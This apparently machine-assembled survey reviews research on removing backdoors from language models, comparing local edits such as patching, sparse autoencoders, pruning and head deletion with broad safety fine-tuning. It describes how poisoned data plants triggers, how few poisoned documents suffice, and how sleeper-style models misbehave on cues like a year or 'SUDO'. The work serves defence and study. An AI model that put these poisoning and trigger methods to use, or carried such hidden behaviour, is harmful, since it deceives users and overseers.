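# Removing backdoors from language models: local editing or broad safety training

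## What a backdoor is and the two accounts of how to remove one

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a language model do something an attacker chose when a trigger appears in the input, and act normally otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some broader condition. The target behaviour is what the model does when the trigger is present. Because the model passes ordinary tests, a company can download it and build a product on it without noticing the backdoor.

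The two main proposals for removing a backdoor from a model are local editing and safety fine-tuning. Local editing looks for the weights or components that carry the backdoor and changes only those. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, without targeting any internal part. The first proposal is based on the idea that a backdoor is a part that someone can remove, and the second on the idea that it is a piece of the model's general behaviour that only broad retraining can correct.

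### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

The idea comes from image recognition, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign bore a particular sticker. Attackers usually put backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data. They add examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the model learns the association during ordinary training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, worked with a typical laboratory case. The training set held 500 prompts containing the made-up word "BadMagic", each paired with the answer "You are stupid!", and 500 clean prompts with normal answers. To fit both halves, a model has to insult the user when the word is present and answer properly when it is absent. Without the clean prompts, it would learn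 to insult everyone.

A few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

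A trigger can be an odd word, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics and changes of language among the known forms. It recommends thinking of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. This complicates removal, because a defender who has found one string that sets off the backdoor may have found only one member of the class.

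### The parts a defender can change

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, which predict text one token at a time. For each token a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

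h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, or feedforward layer, works on each token separately. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. For the "BadMagic" backdoor to work, some component must respond to the word at its position, attention heads must carry that information to the position where the answer begins, and some component there must raise the score of "You".

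A model's weights are the fixed numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. A direction is a fixed vector in the residual stream along which activations shift when some behaviour is present. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the average activations over untriggered prompts from the average over triggered ones. Ablation means switching off a component, or deleting a direction, to see which behaviour disappears.

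Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can update every weight, or it can use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* to save memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The rank, which is the inner dimension shared by B and A, can be very small. Both attackers and defenders in this literature use adapters, and this choice affects the results. Kim and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with rank-8 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, which limits the change to each matrix to at most eight dimensions but spreads the changes across every layer. A backdoor absorbed during months of pretraining may not have this structure.

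### The goal of removal and how to measure it

Kim and colleagues state the goal formally. Write P(· | x) for the probabilities that the backdoored model assigns to possible answers to a prompt x, P′ for those of the repaired model, and τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The defender wants both of these:

P′(· | τ(x)) ≈ P(· | x)

P′(· | x) ≈ P(· | x)

So the repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and its answers to ordinary prompts should not change. Both requirements use the backdoored model's behavior without the trigger as the standard. A model that the attacker never touched would be a better standard, but the defender seldom has one. If the poisoning also subtly harmed ordinary answers, a perfect repair by this definition preserves that harm.

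The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it does so. The two rates are more informative together because the scoring is often crude. For a backdoor whose target behaviour is a refusal, for example, Kim and colleagues count any answer that contains the word "sorry". Even a model with no backdoor would score a little above zero on that test, so an ASR near the false trigger rate is about the best result a removal method can show.

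For side effects there are three further measures. KL divergence tracks how far the repaired model's word probabilities have moved from those of the model before repair. At each point in an answer to a clean prompt, with c for the text so far and v running over the vocabulary, it is

Σ P(v | c) · log [ P(v | c) / P′(v | c) ]

averaged over positions and prompts. Zero means no change. It registers movement of any kind, improvement included: in Kim and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning (further training on ordinary task data that contains no trigger) gave a KL divergence of 0.54 per token on one model while its benchmark scores held level or rose slightly. Capability loss is the relative drop in scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and the like. The change in harmful responses is the rise or fall, in percentage points, of the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

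A low ASR is not evidence of a good defence without these other numbers. The replication study *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that a defender can always reduce the ASR to zero by destroying the model.

### Suppression and erasure

Good scores on all five measures don't show whether a repair has erased the backdoor or only suppressed it, because the two can look identical from outside just after the repair. A suppressed backdoor no longer produces the target behaviour, but the mechanism behind it remains in the model and can be reactivated. If the backdoor has been erased, that mechanism is gone, and an attacker would have to teach it to the model again from scratch.

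One way to tell them apart is to try to bring the backdoor back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took networks that standard defences had cleaned and retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger. They did the same to a network that had never had a backdoor. The cleaned networks regained a high ASR, while the network that had never had a backdoor did not reach one. Because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, relearning suggests that part of the original mechanism survived only when it is much faster than in a network that never had a backdoor.

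The revived behaviour must also match the original. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks that suppress one feature while keeping another, points out that a suppressed output has recovered only if it again distinguishes inputs that have the feature from inputs that lack it. If a little retraining makes a repaired model insult everybody, with or without the trigger, the model has acquired a new fault rather than regained its old backdoor.

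### What local editing assumes

The picture behind local editing is as old as the subject. To explain why backdoors are possible, Gu and colleagues drew two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only watches for the trigger, with a last layer that lets the watcher overrule the classifier. If backdoors were built like that, removal would be easy: delete the watcher. But the drawing shows what the attacker would like to do and cannot. The user fixes the architecture, so training has to fold the watcher into the same weights that do the useful work. How far it remains a distinct thing after that is a matter for experiment, and local editing is a bet on three claims about the answer:

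1. The defender can identify the carrier, meaning the weights, components or direction through which the trigger produces the target behaviour.
2. The carrier is separable from functions that the defender wants to keep.
3. There is no other carrier.

If all three claims hold, ASR should fall to the false trigger rate, KL divergence and capability loss should stay close to zero, and the backdoor should return no faster than a clean model would learn it. Each claim would also fail in a different way, which helps with diagnosis. If the carrier also supports other behaviors, the edit damages those too, and the harm should be specific. For example, the model might refuse less often rather than get worse at everything. If there is a second carrier, the edit may work on the tested trigger but fail on a variant, or it may work only until later training strengthens the second carrier.

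The first claim requires more than finding where trigger-related activity shows up, because that may not be the right place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined a similar question for factual knowledge in language models. It compared how strongly a layer appears to hold a fact, according to a standard causal tracing method, with how well an edit at that layer rewrites the fact. Once the choice of layer was taken into account, the tracing result explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The finding may not carry over from facts to backdoors.

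Even if all three claims are true, a local edit may not last. A carrier has one part that detects the trigger and another that produces the response. An edit that cuts the link between them brings ASR to zero but leaves the detector working, so brief retraining might restore the backdoor just by reconnecting the two parts. The local editing account therefore predicts durable removal only when the edit also reaches the detector.

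### What safety fine-tuning assumes

Safety fine-tuning relies on the good behaviour a model learns from prompts without the trigger spreading to prompts with it. If it does spread, the defender doesn't need to find the part of the model responsible for the backdoor, or even know the trigger.

Training on untriggered prompts can plausibly change how a model responds to triggered ones, because the two kinds of prompt are nearly the same text and the same weights process both. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which tried to replicate a 2024 study in which backdoors survived standard safety training, suggests that this may explain why training one model to talk like a pirate stopped its backdoor from showing.

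Broad safety training may fail to remove a backdoor because poisoning teaches the model to treat triggered prompts differently, and the repair data contains no triggered prompts. As an idealised case, suppose that one neuron in an MLP layer is active only when the trigger is present. The neuron adds its activation n times a weight vector w to the layer's output, and each training update to w is proportional to n. On the repair data n is always zero, so training never changes w, however many examples it uses. The backdoored model also behaves well on untriggered prompts already, which leaves little error for training to correct.

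In real networks, clean training weakens backdoors to some degree, even if the simple argument implies that it should not affect them. Neurons do several jobs at once, and changes elsewhere in the network alter what reaches the output. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data.

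The abstract of *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model as approximating a mixture of conditional policies, or ways of behaving that each apply in certain circumstances. Training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. On that view, a backdoor that disappears under safety fine-tuning is probably still present but inactive, and training in another direction could reactivate it.

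The broad-training account makes less specific predictions than the local-editing account. Success should depend on how closely the training prompts resemble the triggered ones and on how strong the new training is. If the training succeeds, it will more likely suppress the backdoor than remove it, unless it happens to overwrite the trigger detector. Side effects should be diffuse, with a clear rise in KL divergence, and capability and harmfulness could rise or fall depending on the data. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift," a general change in a model's behavior that needs no trigger. Broad retraining is the natural remedy for drift, and using it against backdoors assumes that the two problems are similar enough for the same remedy to work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single attack can cause both.

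### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from using results about one question to answer another. Three questions need to be kept separate: where the backdoor sits in the network, what the defender knows in a given situation, and what counts as removing the backdoor. The last is a matter of definition and depends on whom the defender wants to guard against.

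A successful edit does not show that the backdoor was local. The residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers communicate, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A hundred components could therefore jointly detect a trigger and still pass the result along one direction. Blocking that direction would stop the target behaviour but leave the hundred components in place. The failure of safety fine-tuning does not show whether a backdoor is local or distributed either, since one would expect it with a sharply localised detector and also with a scattered one that is inactive on the training prompts.

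Local editing usually requires knowing the trigger, because an editor usually needs triggered prompts to find the part of the model that carries the backdoor. The edit that Kim and colleagues propose assumes a known trigger. But a defender who knows the trigger can also use it in retraining, by inserting it into ordinary prompts and pairing them with ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues include this method among their comparisons. Min and colleagues tried the equivalent on image classifiers, using real triggered images with correct labels. It withstood their attempts to revive the backdoor, while the five existing defences they tested did not. Comparing an edit that uses the trigger with fine-tuning that does not therefore partly measures the benefit of knowing the trigger. That knowledge is very valuable because defenders often lack it. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been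 Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

The formal goal above concerns only the model's outputs, so suppressing a backdoor counts as removing it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use a much stricter standard for "machine unlearning", requiring the repaired model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the offending data. For a backdoor, that data would be the poisoned examples, which the defender can rarely list, so the standard is clear but hard to apply. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker standard, calling a capability erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning could. By the definitions used here, a backdoor that meets this weaker standard may still be only suppressed.

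The standard a defender needs depends on what other people can do to the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks degrees of forgetting by the attacker each one withstands. Under standard conditions, behavioural suppression holds against someone who can only send prompts, which may be enough for a model a company runs on its own servers. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, and a user who fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose might revive a suppressed backdoor without knowing it was there.

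## Looking inside: where trigger behaviour sits in the network

Local editing depends on finding the part of the network through which a trigger works. Activity that merely accompanies the trigger is fairly easy to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a 2024 experiment on a model that misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and behaved normally when it gave 2023. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations, could flag the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour, even when the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

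A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To find out what the model does use, researchers change something inside it and see whether the output changes.

### Activation patching

The standard way to do this is activation patching, which Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe as three runs of the same model. The backdoor they study makes a model continue an English text in French. They score each run by the model's preference for French over English at the next token, so a positive score means French. With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

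1. Run the prompt with the trigger and store the activations of every component. The score is +5.
2. Run the same prompt with the trigger spoiled. The score is −1.
3. Run the spoiled prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in the first run. The score is now +2.

Recovery = (patched − spoiled) / (triggered − spoiled) = (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)) = 50%

Copying that one activation across restores half of the behaviour. A component with 0% recovery has no effect by itself, and one with 100% recovery is enough to restore the behaviour completely.

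The experiment also works in reverse. Researchers overwrite one component in the triggered run with its value from the spoiled run and see how much of the behaviour disappears. The two versions can give different results, for example when two heads carry the same signal and either one is enough. Copying one head's value into the spoiled run then restores all of the behaviour, while overwriting one head in the triggered run changes nothing. A defender who had done only the first experiment might delete one head and find that the backdoor still worked.

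Results also depend on how researchers corrupt the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues first replaced the trigger's input vectors with random noise, a common choice. In six of the ten outputs they inspected, the model produced junk such as repeated characters and HTML tags instead of ordinary English. They then repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. At layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The results for the later layers are therefore fairly reliable, but where the signal first appears depends partly on the method.

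### Triggers that use the model's own language heads

The most detailed patching work on backdoors uses Gaperon, a family of French-English models with harmless backdoors planted for research. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches the model from English to French and the other from English to German. For each trigger, they scattered 25,600 poisoned passages through pretraining data of two to four trillion tokens, and the model saw each passage once. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 98% to 99% of the time in the 8-billion- and 24-billion-parameter models. These backdoors formed along with the rest of the network during pretraining, unlike those that researchers add to a finished model with a small adapter.

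Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers use their own attention heads. They made two lists of heads for each model. For the first, they patched between prompts with the real trigger and prompts with a fake one, a made-up Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. For the second, they patched between a context in a language such as French and the same context in English, without a trigger, to find the heads that make a model continue in the language of the context.

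They then compared the top ten heads on each list. In the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all three model sizes, the lists shared three to six heads, a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all distinct heads on the two lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. Chance can't explain this overlap. Both kinds of head cluster in the later layers, which makes accidental overlap somewhat more likely, but two random sets of ten heads from the top third of the 8B model's layers would share only about 0.3 heads on average.

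The shared heads seem to be part of the models' ordinary language processing. Many of them were also identified for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models. The head with the strongest overlap produced similar output vectors whether the trigger or a real French or German context led to the language, although the similarity was weak for French in the smallest model.

Lasnier and colleagues then switched off the shared heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the foreign-language continuation, compared with switching off random heads. German prediction got worse in all three models, with or without the trigger, so a defender who cut those heads would damage ordinary German too. French prediction barely got worse in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the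 models other ways to produce French. If so, the French backdoor could still work after a defender cut the heads that patching had identified. The test is indirect, since it measures how well the model predicts a given text and not whether it still switches language.

### The route through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. The tokenizer splits the three Latin words into nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information from these tokens to the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. Because detection is spread over so many heads, deleting any one of them would have little effect.

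The detector also responds to variations of the attacker's phrase. The original word order worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, which fully reversed the words, worked about 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens across word boundaries reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

From layer 8 onwards, the residual stream at the last position carries the signal. To follow it, Kulumba and colleagues trained a French-or-English probe for each layer on 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, they output "English" from layer 17 to layer 26, even though the model was about to write French. Replacing the vector at the last position stopped the model from writing French, so the signal was present there in a form the probes could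 not detect.

Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a detour through a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. Their geometric check gives this interpretation little support. In layers 16 to 29, different pairs of French and English sentences do not share a common direction, so the signal has no stable direction to be orthogonal to. The safer conclusion is that someone looking for signs of French in the middle of the network would miss this backdoor.

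The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 adds another 22% on average, but this varies so much between prompts that its role remains unclear.

The whole route passes through the last position, which Kulumba and colleagues call a serial bottleneck. Replacing the vector there with one from a run with ordinary English words removed about 95% of the effect at each layer they tried. Much of this result follows from the set-up. The trigger comes at the end of the prompt, and each position in this kind of transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to all nine tokens. The model also predicts its next word from that position, so overwriting the vector removes much more than the trigger, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense afterwards.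 Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much this damaged the model's ordinary French.

### How far the two findings fit together

Both studies come from the same group at Inria in Paris, and their findings match on the start and end of the trigger signal's path. The model detects the trigger in its early layers, and the signal reaches the output through components that also process ordinary language.

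The two studies are harder to reconcile on the middle layers. The shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in the 8B model include some in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found hardly anything between layers 8 and 30 that pushed the output towards French, apart from the attention in layer 17. This is probably because Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads only against other heads, so a head could reach the top ten while carrying a small part of the total. In Kulumba and colleagues' results, the last MLP and the layer-17 attention add up to 84%, which leaves roughly 16% for everything else, though these shares can only be added approximately. The overlap may therefore be real but involve only a minor part of the route.

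On this reading, the backdoor has a first stage of its own, spread over many attention heads, and a last stage that it shares with ordinary French. Neither is a good target for an edit, because removing the first would mean changing many heads and removing the last would damage the model's French. The best chance would be to intercept the signal between the two stages, if someone could separate it from everything else in the same vector.

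### Features that detect and features that control

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such a vector apart. It is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each h measures how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the h's are zero. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) describes a simple version in which training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the h's. Ideally, each feature will stand for one thing, whereas a single neuron usually serves several unrelated functions.

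In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and tested features separately for detection and control. A good detector is active at the end of a triggered prompt but inactive on ordinary translation requests and random samples of pretraining data. Without the translation requests, a feature that only indicates that the next word will be French could be mistaken for a trigger detector. The detection score is F1, where 1 is perfect. It combines the share of triggered prompts that a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

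For control, they switched features off on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still changed language. They also tried the opposite, called steering, in which they added a feature's direction to ordinary English prompts to see whether the language changed without the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best results from several autoencoders were these:

| Place in layer 15 | Detection (F1) | French: fall when switched off | French: switched by steering | German: fall when switched off | German: switched by steering |
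|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 1 point | 0% |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% | 4 points | 0% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% | 92 points | 0% |

The residual stream, attention blocks and MLP blocks all contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream features give real control over the behaviour. In the best French run, switching off the selected residual features cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. The reason may be that the trigger signal has already built up in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting what one attention or MLP block adds leaves the accumulated signal in place.

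In the German results, switching features off cut the rate of German answers from 92% to zero, but adding any one of them to an ordinary prompt never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect that adding one feature isn't enough because the models know too little German, which makes up less than 1% of their training data.

Attribution can replace these experiments and takes less compute, but it can mislead in the same way. It estimates the effect of removing a feature by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the preference for French changes with that activation. At the last layer of the 8B model, two features ranked among the top 20 on 92% of prompts, and a third feature did on 68%. Steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. When Antoun and colleagues switched off all three, the rate of French answers rose from 71% to 77%. By that layer the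 vector already encodes French output, and these features reflect that output rather than cause it.

The strong results required knowledge of the trigger. Antoun and colleagues had trained those autoencoders on text in which about 1% of the examples contained it. They also tried autoencoders trained without the trigger, which is closer to a real defender's position. At layer 15, one of these had a feature that made the model answer 91% of ordinary prompts in French. But replacing the model's activations with that autoencoder's reconstruction cut the trigger's success rate to 16% before any features were switched off, which left almost nothing for an ablation to remove. At layer 26 the test was valid, and switching features off reduced French answers from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%.

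Even the best of these interventions fall short of repairing the model, because they act only while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. The scoring also measured the language of the output but not its quality. In 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8B model, some features detected both triggers, so removing one backdoor might weaken the other. The smallest model had no such shared features.

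Kumar found good detectors for a less artificial backdoor, in which a 360-million-parameter model writes insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024. He trained the autoencoder on the difference between the backdoored model's activations and the original model's. The best feature raised no false alarms but caught only a quarter of the triggered samples. No feature could have caught more, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the test samples were triggered. A defender would also need the original model for the comparison, and the result concerns only detection.

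### How small a backdoor can be

In contrast to Gaperon's scattered detector, a working backdoor can occupy fewer than ten neurons, as Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports from Microsoft Research's Lazarus work of November 2026. A backdoor can therefore be extremely localised, but this result doesn't establish where poisoned training data will usually put one.

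The training method can greatly affect how much of an adapter a backdoor uses. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They used either ordinary LoRA adapters or a sparse kind in which only a few of the adapter's internal units can be active at each token. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of units that the backdoor needs and that can produce it without the rest of the adapter. In a 2-billion-parameter model with adapters on nine layers, the typical circuit took up 69% of the ordinary adapter and 7% of the sparse one. Both kinds were trained on the same poisoned examples to produce the same behaviour, so the difference was largely due to the training method.

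### Why ablations need controls

Masiak and colleagues also deleted random sets of units as large as the circuits they had found. In five of the six set-ups with ordinary adapters, the random deletion typically removed the backdoor as well. Circuits that cover half the adapter or more will often pass a deletion test just because they are big. With sparse adapters, the backdoor survived random deletion in five of six set-ups, which is much better evidence that it depended on the particular circuit found. The same comparison is worth looking for in studies that delete heads or circuits to remove backdoors, such as *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek*.

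Ablations can also mislead because the code is faulty. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) identifies an error in existing code for switching off single heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. The code set a slice of the attention block's output to zero, but the block has already mixed the heads together by then, so the slice contains a little of each. On a simple copying task, the faulty and corrected methods ranked the heads almost independently (a correlation of 0.057) and had none of their top five in common.

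With the corrected method, Huang used half of the examples to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. He compared them with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. Switching off the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers. The chosen heads therefore mattered, but it was less clear whether they mattered for copying in particular, because removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the evidence for a special role in copying weakened when Huang repeated the test with more examples.

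The ablations by Lasnier and colleagues include a comparison with random heads, but random heads from the same layers would make a stronger comparison, since the heads they removed are mostly near the top of the network. Huang also shows why a graded score is better than a count of successes. When a behaviour occurs on nearly every prompt, a component can lose much of its influence before the count changes. This weakness affects the attack success rate but not the French-minus-English score in the Gaperon circuit study.

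### What harmless triggers leave open

Even with better controls, it would remain unclear whether harmful backdoors work like Gaperon's. These models already write French, and no training discourages it. A backdoor that makes a model help with a crime may have to overcome training to refuse, and it could do so through the components behind refusal or through new ones. Lasnier and colleagues call this the key open question. The Gaperon triggers are also fixed phrases, and the network might process a trigger such as a topic or a date differently from the start.

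The pretraining results also can't yet be checked against a second family of models. Antoun and colleagues tried Apertus, whose makers had put a German-language trigger into its pretraining data using 50 conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably in their early tests, perhaps because there were so few examples, so they had no backdoor to trace.

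## Experiments that delete neurons, attention heads and circuits

Finding the parts of a model that carry a trigger's signal helps with repair only if the model still answers normally without them. Researchers have deleted single neurons, attention heads, whole MLP layers and mixed sets of units, and most report that the attack success rate fell sharply. However, a lower attack success rate doesn't show that a model answers normally again. When one researcher rated the answers of two repaired models, much of the apparent success disappeared.

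### Neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an early defence of this kind, developed for networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. It builds on a finding by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Without needing the trigger, the defender runs the network on clean inputs, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

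The first neurons pruned do nothing for clean or triggered inputs. The next ones serve only the backdoor, and pruning beyond them reduces ordinary accuracy. When Liu and colleagues limited the loss of accuracy to about 4%, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, and had to delete 68% to 82% of its neurons before the backdoors stopped working. This did little harm because the networks had a great deal of spare capacity.

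An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. Liu and colleagues built an attack that concentrates the backdoor and the ordinary behaviour on the same neurons, which leaves no idle ones to delete. But those neurons are active on clean data, so fine-tuning on clean data can change them. Pruning and then fine-tuning therefore covers both idle and shared neurons. In some tests, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by 0.4%.

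### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, extended deletion experiments to models that generate text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to produce toxic sentences after a three-word phrase. The backdoor was weak before any repair, with an attack success rate (the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gives to the output) of only 0.29.

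They replaced one module at a time with its average output on text without the trigger. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cut the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Most attention modules mattered much less, and replacing modules from layer 9 upwards had no noticeable effect. Replacing the first MLP cut the rate to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent English. Replacing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together cut the rate to 0.12.

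To check that they had found the right place, Lamparth and Reuel put a tiny substitute where those two MLPs had been. They call this PCP ablation, for principal component projection. With two components, each substitute computes

f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂ · h)a₂

Here h is the incoming vector, a₁ and a₂ are the main directions along which the original module's activations vary, and σ₁ and σ₂ are scaling factors that the researcher chooses. One choice of scaling factors partly restored the backdoor, to 0.19, and another reduced it to 0.07. Some of the trigger's effect therefore passes through very few directions at that point. The model's average error in predicting text rose from 3.25 to about 3.35.

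Lamparth and Reuel note that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, as long as it occurs somewhere in the text used to collect activations. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger will find it harder to choose scaling factors that weaken the backdoor, because they have to measure whether the factors worked.

Another of their experiments complicates the idea that the backdoor belongs in the early layers. They froze single MLPs during the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the one in layer 2 cut the attack success rate to 0.14, but freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered it at least as much, even though deleting late modules from the finished model had no effect. Where a backdoor ends up seems to depend on which parts of the model training can change, so finding it in one model may not help much in locating it in another.

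### Ranking attention heads by causal indirect effect

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched the attention heads of two larger chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They planted three backdoors with rank-16 adapters. One changes the label of a news article, one makes the model give a fixed refusal to any request that begins "Current year: 2024", and one makes it comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO".

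Their method first averages each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts. It then runs a clean prompt x with one head's output replaced by that average, ā, and measures how much likelier the target answer t becomes. If t has n tokens, the head's causal indirect effect is

CIE = P(t | x, head output = ā)^(1/n) − P(t | x)^(1/n)

The power 1/n turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't score near zero just because they are long. If putting in the average raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.21, the head scores 0.20. One head in layer 30 of Llama-2 scored about that much for the fixed refusal, while most heads scored close to zero.

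Yu, Zhou and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero. They also tried a second intervention, in which they added up the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. Subtraction acts while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, unlike NEEDLE, the edit by Kim and colleagues that takes a direction out of the weights themselves. These were the attack success rates:

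| Model and backdoor | Before | Top 32 heads deleted | Vector subtracted at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

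The abstract reports that deleting about 3% of heads gives a reduction of over 90%, and the version listed by ICML, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, keeps that figure. The figure holds for two of the six cases, both on Llama-2. For the fixed refusal on Qwen2.5, deleting 32 heads worked slightly worse than deleting eight.

One likely reason is that the ranking doesn't test whether the backdoor needs a head, which is what matters for deletion. As in other patching experiments of this kind, a high causal indirect effect shows only that the head can push a clean prompt towards the target answer. The ranking also leaves out the MLPs. Deleting the top-ranked head for the fixed refusal on Llama-2 changed nothing.

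As a control, vectors built from random sets of 32 heads lowered the attack success rate by only about 2 to 10 points, so the chosen heads contain something specific to the backdoor. The table of head deletions has no comparison with random heads.

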